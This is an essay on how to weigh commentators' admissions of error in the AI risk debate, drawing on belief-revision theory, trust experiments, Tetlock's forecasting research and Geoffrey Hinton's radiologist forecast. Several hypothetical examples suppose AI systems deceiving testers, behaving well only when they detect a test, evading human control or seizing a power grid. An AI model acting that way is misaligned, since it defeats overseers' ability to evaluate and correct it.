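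One worried participant summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the worried side's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", where conjunctive means that several things all have to happen. Sceptics expect a catastrophe to need a long run of failures, so avoiding any one of them would prevent it. Many worried people think survival needs several things to go right. If humanity has to get three things right, with a 90% chance each time, it fails 27.1% of the time, the same as with three separate routes to catastrophe. Someone who sees the problem this way can admit that one of the three is already safe and still expect trouble from the other two.

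The researchers found more general beliefs behind this. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would refute either belief.

### Which belief to give up

General beliefs are hard to refute because they yield predictions only when combined with other assumptions. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a physical hypothesis alone. If the prediction fails, at least one assumption in the group is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to nearly everything people believe. On his account, a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others, and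 no belief is safe from revision.

Suppose a commentator predicts that a new AI system will deceive its testers, and it doesn't. She may have been wrong that training teaches deception, or she may have overestimated how capable the system was or how good the test was at catching lies. Only the first error affects her warning. The failed prediction is consistent with all three, so she can almost always admit an error that leaves her warning intact, and she may be right to do so.

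Scientists face the same problem when they design experiments to decide between rival theories. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict the result of an experiment that doesn't test it directly, so its supporters hold the prediction with little confidence. The paper also warns that the search for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to one that concerns only a peripheral claim. A failed prediction may then be embarrassing without doing much damage to the theory.

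Probability can help show where the blame belongs. Suppose the commentator was 90% sure that training teaches deception and 60% sure that the test would catch it, and treated these as independent. For simplicity, assume the prediction could come true only if both were right. It then had a 54% chance of coming true and a 46% chance of failing. That 46% includes a 36% chance that training does teach deception but the test misses it. After the failure, her confidence about training should therefore fall from 90% to about 78%, and her confidence in the test from 60% to about 13%. She would be right to blame the test, but she could not say that the result had no bearing on her main belief.

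In their work on the logic of belief revision in the 1980s, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson ranked a person's beliefs by "entrenchment", from the easiest to give up to the hardest. If two beliefs together lead to a false conclusion, the person drops the less entrenched one, or both if they rank equally. If one belief implies another, the implied belief must rank at least as high, because nobody can consistently drop it and keep the first. "AI systems will deceive their overseers by 2027" implies "AI systems will deceive their overseers some day", so the version with the date is never harder to give up than the version without it. This is one reason specific forecasts are so easy to concede.

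The formal rules don't determine which beliefs should rank highest, so two people can follow them perfectly and draw opposite lessons from the same failed prediction. But a listener can check whether a commentator's ranking has stayed the same. If she used to call the test the best available and calls it worthless once it goes against her, she has probably changed her ranking to suit the result.

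### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect their central ideas, because otherwise they would abandon good theories at the first faulty measurement. He divided a research programme into a hard core, which its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. As PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* explains, he judged programmes by whether they made progress. Adjustments should lead to new predictions, some of which should turn out to be correct. If the adjustments only explain away failures, the programme is degenerating.

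Astronomy has an example of each kind. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving quite as Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predictions, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, close to the sun, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without confirming that it existed. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, which showed that the error was in the core theory, Newton's laws.

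Le Verrier's reasoning was much the same in both cases, and at first it was reasonable. A great deal of other evidence supported Newton's laws, while the list of known planets could clearly grow. He also said where to look, so other people could find out that he was wrong about Vulcan.

When a commentator keeps her conclusion and blames an assumption for a failed prediction, a novice can ask what she now predicts. Suppose she says the AI system behaved honestly because it recognised that it was being tested. If she is right, it should behave worse when researchers remove the signs of a test. If she says only that the system wasn't advanced enough, and won't say what would be, she has made no new prediction. The same question applies to a sceptic who thought AI couldn't do mathematics. He may explain its high exam marks by saying that it had memorised the answers. He should then expect it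 to fail on newly written problems, and if it solves those too, his explanation no longer holds.

The new prediction has to come before its result, because anyone can find a repair that fits facts already known. A novice can check this by comparing dates, without judging the science. But Lakatos set no deadline, and a programme that looks exhausted can recover, so his test is better for comparing repairs than for showing when somebody should give up.

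Even scholars who volunteer to have their theories tested rarely abandon them. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) found this in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, for which they surveyed and interviewed 29 people who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Many came away with a better idea of when each theory holds. A commentator who narrows her claim after a failure may likewise be learning when it holds.

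Repairs add up, even when each is reasonable. The commentator who blamed a faulty test should have gone from 90% to 78% on her main belief. If a second prediction fails and she blames another assumption that she had also held at 60%, she should drop to about 59%. A third failure, blamed on yet another assumption held at 60%, should take her to about 37%. After three concessions that each seem minor, she should think her main belief more likely false than true.

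## Admissions on minor points and the trust they earn

People tend to think better of someone who admits a mistake, so a commentator's small concessions can make her listeners more confident in her conclusion, even when they should make her slightly less confident in it herself. The seventeenth-century French moralist La Rochefoucauld thought people confess small faults to persuade others that they have no large ones. A commentator who admits errors only because she likes to keep her facts straight will benefit from the effect too.

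### How a small admission vouches for the rest

Suppose a commentator worried about AI writes that she overstated the size of a data centre and has corrected the figure. A reader might infer that she is honest, because she didn't have to mention the mistake, and that she would also say so if something important had turned out to be false. Since she has said nothing of the kind, the reader might conclude that the rest of her case must be sound.

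Readers can fairly take a commentator's correction of a figure as a sign of honesty, but it is weak evidence that she would also give up the claim she is known for. She risks almost nothing by correcting the figure, whereas she could lose an audience by giving up the claim. And even a completely honest commentator can admit only the errors she has noticed.

An example with invented numbers shows how much trust the correction deserves. Suppose a third of commentators are candid and admit nearly every error they find, a third are selective and admit only the small ones, and a third are stubborn and admit hardly anything. If they found a wrong figure in their own work, 90% of the candid ones would correct it, as would 80% of the selective ones and 10% of the stubborn ones. After seeing the correction, the reader should put the chance that this commentator is candid at 50%, selective at 44% and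 stubborn at 6%.

The chance that she is candid has risen from 33%, so the reader is right to trust her more. But nearly all of the increase comes from ruling out stubbornness, and she is still almost as likely to be selective as candid. If she had admitted that her main reason was false, which the three types might do 80%, 10% and 5% of the time, the chance that she is candid would be 84%.

### Experiments on admitting error

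Trust in an expert has several parts, and an admission can raise one while lowering another. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) asked 237 people to read an invented blog post by a scientist and rate him on pairs of opposites such as "competent–incompetent" and "honest–dishonest". The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named expertise, integrity and benevolence (concern for other people).

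A year later, in *No harm in being self-corrective* (2021), the same three psychologists, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, tested how readers reacted to a science blogger who admitted overgeneralising a result in an earlier post. They report that readers rated him lower on expertise than a blogger who made no such admission, but higher on integrity and benevolence. He had misdescribed the research, but the research itself was not in question.

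Altenmüller and colleagues ran two experiments with German speakers to find out what happens when a researcher doubts his own findings. In Study 1, 337 people read one version of an invented interview with a psychologist, Dr Romberg, about an old study of his on group size. In half of the versions he volunteered that the results were "probably not quite right" because the study had weaknesses. In the other half he said it had no weaknesses. He then discussed reforms meant to make psychology more reliable, such as publishing the data behind each study, and said he would adopt none, some or many of them, depending on the version.

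Admitting weaknesses raised ratings of Romberg's integrity and benevolence by about 0.3 points on a six-point scale, but made no clear difference to ratings of his expertise or to how credible people expected his future research to be. His plans for reform mattered far more. The expected credibility of his future research averaged about 2.9 if he rejected the reforms, 4.2 if he promised to adopt some of them and 4.3 if he promised many. The gap between "some" and "many" could easily be chance (p = .87), as could the gap in expertise ratings (p = .35).

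Promising any reform therefore helped Romberg a great deal, and promising more added hardly anything. The experiment can't show whether readers would also reward a small admission as generously as a large one, because Altenmüller and colleagues varied the size of the promised reforms but not the size of the admitted error. Each participant also read only one version, so nobody could compare a modest promise with a bold one. Someone who comes across a single post by a commentator is in much the same position.

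The researchers left out another 105 people, a fifth of the 521 who finished the questionnaire, who could not say correctly whether Romberg had criticised his study or whether he planned reforms. These people had just read the interview. Some of the audience for any real admission will probably not notice it.

#### Admission compared with silence

In Study 1, Romberg either admitted weaknesses or claimed there were none, and the claim may have looked like bragging. The results therefore couldn't show whether Romberg gained by admitting weaknesses or lost by denying them. In Study 2, some participants read an interview in which the researcher, now called Dr Kugler, described his earlier findings without expressing doubt or certainty. The table gives the average ratings by 288 people, again on six-point scales.

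| What Kugler said about his earlier findings | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of future research |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had no doubts and regarded them as definite | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Nothing about doubt or certainty | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| He had some doubts and regarded them as preliminary | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |

Kugler did no better by expressing doubt than by saying nothing, since all the differences between the two are small enough to be chance. He did clearly worse on every measure when he denied having doubts. A separate part of Study 2 tested promises of reform again, with 322 people and another invented researcher. On average, they rated the credibility of his future research 4.31 when he promised reforms, 3.76 when he was undecided and 3.46 when he refused.

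Unlike the blogger, Romberg and Kugler did not lose any reputation for expertise by expressing doubt. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that wording partly explains the difference. Romberg said he doubted the study "according to my current methodological knowledge", which implies that he has learned something since, while the blogger may just have seemed careless. If they are right, how much an error damages an expert's reputation can depend on whether he presents it as a slip or as something he did before he knew better.

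#### Humility in general

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 people in total. Intellectual humility here means awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs might be limited or wrong. In one experiment, 317 people read about an invented scientist researching treatments for long COVID. In one version, a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In another, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows", and a third version did not comment on her character.

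Moore's trustworthiness averaged 6.43 in the humble version, 6.17 in the neutral one and 5.62 in the assertive one. The difference between humble and neutral was just short of statistical significance. When Koetke and colleagues asked whether people believed her research, the humble version scored 4.85 and the neutral one 5.00, again with no clear difference, while the assertive one scored only 4.45. These results are much like Kugler's. But in the next experiment, in which 369 people read about a psychologist who studied conversations across political divides, the humble version did beat the neutral one, by 6.46 to 5.98.

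Humility can therefore earn more trust than silence, but not reliably. Appearing overconfident lowered trust in all of these experiments. Moore's readers were also responding to a colleague's praise of her character, and she never admitted a specific mistake.

#### Giving up a whole finding

Another group of psychologists tested a much larger admission, in five experiments with 2,420 people. Participants in the first two read an invented news article about a scientist whose best-known discovery had failed when an independent researcher repeated the work. Depending on the version, the scientist replied "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", insisted that the effect was real, or declined to comment. Participants credited the scientist who admitted error with more expertise, integrity and benevolence than the one who insisted or declined to comment. Participants in later experiments were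 also more willing to let the government fund the research of the scientist who admitted error.

Declining to comment was worse than admitting error here, but silence did Kugler no harm. This may be because nobody had challenged Kugler, while this scientist was avoiding a direct question. A commentator whose forecast has visibly failed is in the scientist's position, so she probably has more to gain from an admission than someone who volunteers a mistake nobody had noticed.

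The scientist's admission did not clearly raise participants' trust in science or medicine as a whole. It was a good reason to think better of the scientist, but since the scientist had just given up the discovery, it was a bad reason to believe in it. Similarly, when a commentator on AI concedes a point that her conclusion depends on, it can make sense to trust her more and believe her conclusion less.

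### Small flaws in an attractive picture

Marketing researchers have studied how a small flaw affects a product's appeal. In *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) sold chocolate bars to 235 students on a university campus. The seller told them that the chocolate was a consumer favourite, chilled and about half the normal price. Some also heard that the bar was a bit broken, and could see this through the wrapper.

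Students about to sit an exam bought an average of 0.41 bars each if the chocolate was broken and 0.21 if it was whole. Students walking around campus bought an average of 0.25 if it was broken and 0.43 if it was whole. The researchers call the first result the blemishing effect and think it occurs when people are too busy or distracted to weigh everything they hear.

They found the same reversal with hiking boots. For half of the participants, they replaced one of the boots' advantages, a wide choice of colours, with a minor drawback, a choice of only two. On a seven-point scale, this raised interest in buying the boots from 3.29 to 4.26 among distracted people and lowered it from 4.24 to 3.36 among people who could concentrate.

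The order of the information also mattered. In another experiment the flaw was a damaged shoebox in a photograph of the boots. On a scale from −3 to 3, distracted people rated the boots 2.17 if they saw the box after reading about the boots' good points, and 1.45 if they saw it before. They also thought more highly of the good points when the flaw came last. Ein-Gar and colleagues believe that inattentive people who see a minor flaw return to their first impression and strengthen it.

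This would be a different process from the one in the experiments on scientists, because it doesn't require anyone to think the speaker is honest. The researchers checked this with 75 more people and found no sign that the damaged box made the seller seem more trustworthy, though a modest effect could go undetected in a group that small. If the effect holds for arguments as well as boots, a commentator who ends a confident interview with a small correction might leave half-attentive listeners more convinced than if she had made none.

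These findings about products such as chocolate bars may well not apply to arguments. Several of the differences were also barely statistically significant, so the true effects may be much smaller. Ein-Gar and colleagues tested only minor flaws, and thought serious or central ones would quite likely put people off however they came up.

Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart, in *Positively useless*, found a related effect in online reviews. Adding an irrelevant review to several favourable ones made people like a product more, but only if the irrelevant review came with a bad rating, such as one star. People then felt more confident that they had complete information. A reader who finishes a long list of a commentator's trivial errors may feel the same unjustified confidence.

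#### Messages that mention the other side

Admitting a weakness resembles what persuasion researchers call a two-sided message, one that includes points against its own conclusion. Researchers who pooled 107 comparisons, covering 20,111 people, found two-sided and one-sided messages equally persuasive on average. The correlation between using a two-sided message and persuading people was −0.002, where 0 means no difference. Results varied a good deal, and a new comparison could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27.

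Some of this variation depends on whether the speaker refutes the opposing point. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised an objection without refuting it were no more credible than one-sided messages and were less persuasive.

These results concern mentioning an opponent's argument, and may not carry over to admitting one's own past error. If they do, a commentator will persuade more people by saying "I got the data centre's size wrong, but nothing in my argument depended on it" than by only correcting the figure. Her claim that nothing depended on the figure may well be true. A listener can check it against what she wrote before the correction, and shouldn't accept it just because it came with an admission.

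None of these experiments asked readers to sort a speaker's admissions by their importance to the speaker's main claim, or compared a small admission with a large one by the same person. It is therefore unknown how well readers make this distinction when they try. Readers' similar responses to "some" and "many" reforms suggest that many people don't try unless prompted.

### Weighing a list of errors

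Commentators sometimes publish lists of everything they got wrong over a year. Readers can assess such a list by writing next to each error what it supported in the commentator's earlier work, then estimating how far losing that support should move the main conclusion. This is a better test than counting the errors, even though a long list looks thorough.

A hypothetical sceptic has argued for years that fears of an AI catastrophe are misplaced. His two reasons are that AI systems cannot get far without a person correcting them, and that companies would notice a misbehaving system and switch it off before it did serious harm. In December he publishes a list of ten of his own mistakes and adds that his overall view hasn't changed.

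| | The error he admits | What it supported | Rise in his estimate of the risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He expected a new model in the autumn, and it came out in the spring | A passing remark | 0 |
| 2 | He credited a quotation to the wrong researcher | Nothing | 0 |
| 3 | He said AI would never draw hands properly | A joke in his talks | 0 |
| 4 | He gave a data centre's electricity use in the wrong unit | A column on energy bills | 0 |
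| 5 | He thought few students would use chatbots | A column on schools | 0 |
| 6 | He expected an AI start-up to go bankrupt, and it is making a profit | Advice to investors | 0 |
| 7 | He said AI systems would need correcting every few minutes, and they now work alone for hours | One of his two reasons | 4.5 |
| 8 | He expected a bill on AI to pass, and it failed | Nothing | 0 |
| 9 | He doubted that an AI system had solved an old mathematical problem, and it had | An example of companies exaggerating | 0.1 |
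| 10 | He called a critic a fool | Nothing | 0 |

The figure for item 7 is the swing multiplied by his loss of confidence. Suppose his earlier writing implies a 1% chance of catastrophe if AI systems need constant correction and a 6% chance if they don't. He used to be 95% sure that they need it, and is now only 5% sure. His estimate should rise from 1.25% to 5.75%, more than four times what it was. Item 9 adds a little, and the other eight add nothing.

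These figures are guesses, but even if item 7 were worth only 2 points, it would still outweigh the rest of the list many times over. The sceptic may have a good reason for keeping his overall view, but he needs to give it, because one of his two original reasons no longer holds. The other may be weaker too, because people are less likely to notice a system misbehaving if it works for hours without anyone checking it.

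Counting the items would mislead both his admirers and his opponents. Admirers could say that a man who admits ten mistakes must be honest about the rest, and opponents could say that a man who makes ten mistakes in a year isn't worth listening to. Both would be giving item 7 no more weight than the other nine, and it is easy to overlook because it is listed between a start-up's profits and a failed bill.

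The number of errors is some evidence about his reliability, particularly if they lean in one direction. Six of the ten (items 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9) concern how well AI or its makers would do, and in all six he expected too little. If he were equally likely to expect too much or too little, all six would lean the same way in only about one list in 32. He may habitually underestimate AI, which would be a reason to doubt his other forecasts about it. But the pattern is weaker evidence than those odds imply, because he chose which mistakes to list and a single year of unexpectedly fast progress could have produced most of them.

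A list can also leave out the error that matters most. A reader who has written down the sceptic's two reasons can check whether any events count against either one, and whether the list mentions them. Suppose that during the same year a company discovered a misbehaving system only after it had done serious damage. That would count against his belief that companies would step in early enough, but none of his ten items mentions it. If nothing like this has happened, the list may be complete, and item 7 is still the only one that requires him to rethink his case.

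## Blaming timing, near misses and unforeseeable events

A forecaster can hardly deny a public failure, but she can admit it and still defend the thinking behind her forecast. She might say "It will happen, just later than I said" or "nobody could have seen that coming". Such excuses are sometimes true, but a listener who accepted them all would never learn anything from a failed forecast.

### How political experts explained their failures

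The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected excuses like these from specialists in world politics. In studies published in 1998 and 1999, he asked them for predictions, waited until the outcomes were known, and questioned them again. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to last or become harsher.

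Most of the experts who were wrong did not seriously revise their beliefs. Those who had misjudged the Soviet Union often pointed out that hardliners attempted a coup in 1991 and almost succeeded. Those who had misjudged South Africa tended to say that events there could easily have turned out differently without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

Tetlock described five defences of this kind in 1999 and seven in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In one of the seven, the forecaster claims to have made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side, which is a flattering concession. The table lists the other six, with invented examples from the AI debate.

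| Excuse | How a commentator on AI might put it |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I said jobs would disappear if companies adopted AI, and they haven't adopted it." |
| An outside shock intervened | "The war cut off the supply of chips." |
| It almost happened | "The system would have shut down the power grid if one engineer had been asleep." |
| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming, but in 2030." |
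| Nobody can predict such things | "Technology is too chaotic for anyone to forecast." |
| An unlikely event occurred | "I gave it a 10% chance, and it happened." |

Tetlock found that experts with a high "need for closure", roughly a liking for quick and settled answers, used these defences most when their forecasts failed. Experts who had been very confident at the start were also more likely to use them. He measured need for closure by asking experts how far they agreed with eight statements such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways". He also asked them whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was, and two people who did not know his hypotheses graded the replies from 1 to 7 for how well they combined conflicting causes. The two measures gave very similar results.

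Mistaken experts who relied heavily on the defences tended to keep their confidence, while those who did not rely on them lowered theirs. This alone doesn't prove the defences were bad. If a freak event really did spoil a sound forecast, the forecaster should say so and keep most of her confidence. Tetlock warned against treating every defence as bias.

#### How much the experts should have learned

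The book contains stronger evidence, from a project that ran for almost 20 years. Tetlock placed experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, to "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and criticise their own thinking. He then compared how much each group changed its mind with how much it should have under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

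Suppose an expert is 75% sure that her view of Soviet politics is right and gives her rival's view the other 25%. She says in advance that reform has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is. Reform then happens. The probability that she was right and reform would happen was 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, and the probability that her rival was right and reform would happen was 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. These are equal, so her confidence should fall from 75% to 50%.

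When their forecasts were wrong, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs only 19%, according to two reviews of the book, Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* and LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*. In the example, a fox would end up at about 60% and a hedgehog at about 70%. When their forecasts came true, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%, LeCompte reports. Foxes therefore learned about equally from success and failure, while hedgehogs moved about four times as far after a success. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

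Excuses don't explain this gap well. The expert in the example gave the 20% figure herself before the event, and it should already have allowed for shocks and bad luck. If she cites bad luck afterwards to avoid dropping to 50%, she is counting it twice. She would have a better reason to resist the drop if she had learned something new, such as that the reform was a sham. Tetlock's experts may also have given their numbers without much thought, since they were answering a survey and had little to lose.

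#### Near misses for oneself and for rivals

Tetlock's experts often said that a failed forecast had nearly come true and so shouldn't count against them. Collins notes that almost none of them made the same allowance for someone else's failed forecast. Tetlock tried giving everyone partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they would have matched the foxes' accuracy only if the credits were implausibly large.

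Experts were much less willing to accept near misses that threatened their theories. Some scholars believe that when one state threatens to become too powerful, other states always unite to stop it, which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock asked experts to consider ways Germany might have won. For example, it might have won the Battle of Britain if its air force had kept attacking British airbases and radar stations. Experts committed to the theory resisted these suggestions more than others did. They seldom denied that Germany could have acted differently, and more often replied that it would have made little difference. An expert can therefore excuse a failed forecast by saying that it nearly came true, but still insist that the outcome was inevitable when someone uses a near miss to question his theory.

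### Testing the excuses

A listener will need the commentator's dated statements for most of these tests, because people tend to misremember forecasts. Even Tetlock's experts remembered their own as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate.

#### Timing

If a commentator says that only her timing was off, the listener can ask her for a new deadline, such as 2030, because a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can't be shown to be wrong.

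A commentator who replaces a missed date with a new one should still lose some confidence in her main claim. Suppose she is 70% sure that AI systems are learning to evade human control. She thinks a serious incident by the end of 2025 is 50% likely if they are, and 5% likely if they aren't. When 2025 ends without an incident, her confidence should drop to about 55%. If she moves the date to the end of 2027, keeps the same two probabilities, and again sees no incident, it should drop to about 39%.

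It also matters whether her advice depended on the date. People who expect a disaster within two years might reasonably leave their jobs or spend their savings. If the disaster is 30 years away, they will have harmed themselves for nothing, and advising them to do this was wrong even if the disaster eventually comes. But if she only urged governments to pay for safety research that takes decades, a delay of five years would hardly affect her advice.

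The timing excuse is fair when the commentator gave a range that hasn't run out, or when she named steps that would come first and they are now happening. It is weaker when she can point only to a long-term trend. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs said the world was moving in the direction they predicted and the forecasting period was too short. But they held conflicting ideologies, as Collins points out, so only a few of them could have been right about the long term.

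#### Outside shocks

An unforeseeable event excuses a failed forecast only if the theory behind the forecast doesn't cover events of that kind. A commentator might argue that competition makes AI companies too reckless to slow down, and predict that one of them will release a dangerous system by June. If an earthquake destroys the company's data centre in May, the failed forecast doesn't count against her theory. If the company delays the release because its own staff think the system is unsafe, she may call that unforeseeable too, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, because her theory is about how companies behave in that situation.

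The listener can also check whether other people predicted the event. One correct prediction among thousands may be luck. But if many informed people had warned of the event in writing, the commentator can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it. The excuse is fair when the event had little to do with her subject and few people expected it. In that case, she should expect her original forecast to come true once the event's effects have passed, and be willing to say so.

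#### Near misses

Suppose a worried commentator predicted that an AI system would cause a major blackout in 2026. A system got into a power grid's controls, but an engineer stopped it with minutes to spare, and the commentator says her forecast almost came true. In the same year, a sceptic's prediction that a large AI company would go bankrupt failed because the company got a loan just in time. If the commentator gave him no credit for that near miss, she has no good reason to claim credit for her own. She should also give herself less credit for any forecast that only just came true.

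Consistency has to be backed by specific evidence that the event nearly happened, because two rivals could generously excuse each other's bad forecasts. *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, a response to Tetlock's work, uses such evidence to defend some claims about near misses. It argues there is strong evidence that Lenin's followers would not have overthrown the Kerensky government if he had died in early 1917, and that no other party seems to have seriously considered a similar coup. A commentator would need evidence of this sort, such as the grid's control records and the engineer's account, and not just the assertion that "things could easily have gone differently."

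#### Unmet conditions, chaos and bad luck

A forecaster who blames an unmet condition should be able to show that she stated it beforehand. Suppose she predicted in 2023 that AI would eliminate most translators' jobs, but publishers refused to accept machine translation and the job losses didn't happen. Her forecast was never tested if it included the words "if publishers accept machine translation", but it failed if she added that condition in 2026.

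Someone who says that nobody can predict technology should become less sure of all her predictions about it, including her main conclusion. Collins found it somewhat amusing that forecasters who had rated themselves highly at the start of Tetlock's project sounded like complete sceptics about forecasting by the end. If a commentator responds to a failed forecast by saying that AI is unpredictable, but is certain of catastrophe a week later, she is using the excuse only where it suits her. The excuse is fair if she said the same thing before the failure and gave wide ranges.

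When a commentator has made many forecasts with probabilities attached, bad luck is the easiest excuse to check. Someone who makes ten independent forecasts, each with 90% confidence, has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong, so a single miss is unsurprising. The chance of four or more misses is only about 1.3%. After four misses, a listener should suspect that events she calls 90% likely happen closer to 60% of the time.

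### Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that led to today's AI, is one of the best-known people to warn that AI could escape human control. He is also known for a failed forecast on a much narrower subject. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans.

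The New Republic quotes Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Deep learning is the technique behind most modern AI. He called the outcome "completely obvious", but allowed that it might take ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recalls that he also compared working radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet.

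His forecast was about how well AI would perform. To get from that to his advice about how many doctors hospitals would need, he had to assume that radiologists would have little left to do once AI was better at their work. Toulmin calls this kind of assumption a warrant.

#### The 2025 admission

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he admitted focusing too narrowly on image analysis, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that he clarified he had been speaking purely about image analysis. If he focused too narrowly, he made a mistake about the job, but if he only ever meant image analysis, he may just have been unclear. By then, he expected AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

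The timing excuse fails both tests. When he returned to the subject in 2026, he said that AI would do nearly all the scans "in the end", without giving a date that anyone could check. His advice had also depended heavily on the date. Specialist training in radiology often takes five or six years in the United States, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have finished in 2021 or 2022, about when his five-year forecast fell due. Her training would have been wasted if AI had taken over by then, but if it takes until 2046, she will have had a career of more than 20 years.

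Limiting the forecast to image analysis doesn't justify the advice either. Radiologists also consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. If Hinton wasn't talking about that work, he had no good reason to tell hospitals to stop training people to do it.

Hinton's narrow forecast has done better than his advice, though people disagree about how much better. One comment in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* sets the final deadline at November 2026, ten years after he spoke. The thread also includes the view that he was mostly right about the technology, because AI now beats the average radiologist at many tasks, but completely wrong about its effect on society. Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, is less impressed with the technology. He writes that it does well where there are clean data, but that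 such cases are a minority and people still have to choose the right AI model for each question.

#### The 2026 admission

Hinton went further in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, a Big Technology interview clip dated June 8, 2026. He called the forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons besides timing.

He had overlooked the effect of cheaper scans on demand. The cost of a scan includes the radiologist's time, so if AI helps radiologists work faster, scans become cheaper and doctors order more of them. Suppose AI lets each radiologist read 25% more scans a day. If the number of scans stays the same, hospitals need 20% fewer radiologists. If it rises by 25%, they need as many as before, and if it rises by 37.5%, they need 10% more.

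Hinton had also misunderstood what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student, a qualified doctor who didn't particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton now said that radiologists would keep doing other work, such as discussing treatments with patients.

He still used timing as an excuse, saying that AI was taking over the reading of scans "in a much slower time scale than I predicted". But when the interviewer suggested that he had simply been early, he replied that he was "way early because I didn't understand enough". He had once told people to stop training radiologists, so it was a large retreat to say he didn't know for sure whether there would be more or fewer of them than today.

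He also said that he hadn't thought of the forecast as a public statement, since it was "just a lecture at a hospital". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he made it on stage at a machine learning conference. He may have been remembering another occasion, but the venue doesn't affect whether the forecast was right.

#### What happened to radiologists

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In March 2026 there were about 4,333 job openings, which took an average of 130 days to fill. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The Decoder reports that the number of radiologists has also increased since 2016 at the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI to help with routine tasks.

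These figures fit the 2026 admission better than the 2025 one. If Hinton had been wrong only about the date, the spread of AI tools should at least have begun to reduce the need for radiologists. By his estimate, US regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, and radiologists use them a lot. Yet hospitals can't find as many radiologists as they want.

Demand has grown partly because of AI, but also because Americans have got older and more of them have health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Anyone could have predicted in 2016 that the population would age, and the Act was already law, so Hinton's defenders could not convincingly call these changes outside shocks. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. That rule protects radiologists' jobs however good AI becomes,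 and a forecast about the profession has to take such rules into account.

The shortage is less reliable evidence than the growth in numbers, because forecasts like Hinton's may have contributed to it. The doctor in training who wrote The New Republic's article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. But a practising radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiology is still one of the most competitive specialties, so there are probably plenty of applicants.

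#### Comparing the two admissions

Neither admission has much effect on Hinton's warning that AI could escape human control. That warning depends on AI becoming more capable than people, which has almost nothing to do with the demand for medical scans. A listener might still reasonably trust his predicted dates a little less.

In December 2025, seven months after his first admission, Hinton predicted that AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" in 2026 (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*). The admission gave him little reason to hesitate over this prediction, because if he was wrong only about how soon AI would read scans, he could still believe that people lose their jobs once AI can do their main task.

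The 2026 admission weakens that belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 60% chance of causing mass unemployment if employers need far fewer people once AI can do a job's main task, and a 20% chance if they don't. Someone who was 90% sure of the first case should put the chance of mass unemployment at 56%. If the radiology case lowers her confidence to 60%, her estimate should fall to 44%. The 2025 admission, taken at face value, would leave her estimate at 56% and change only the date she expects.

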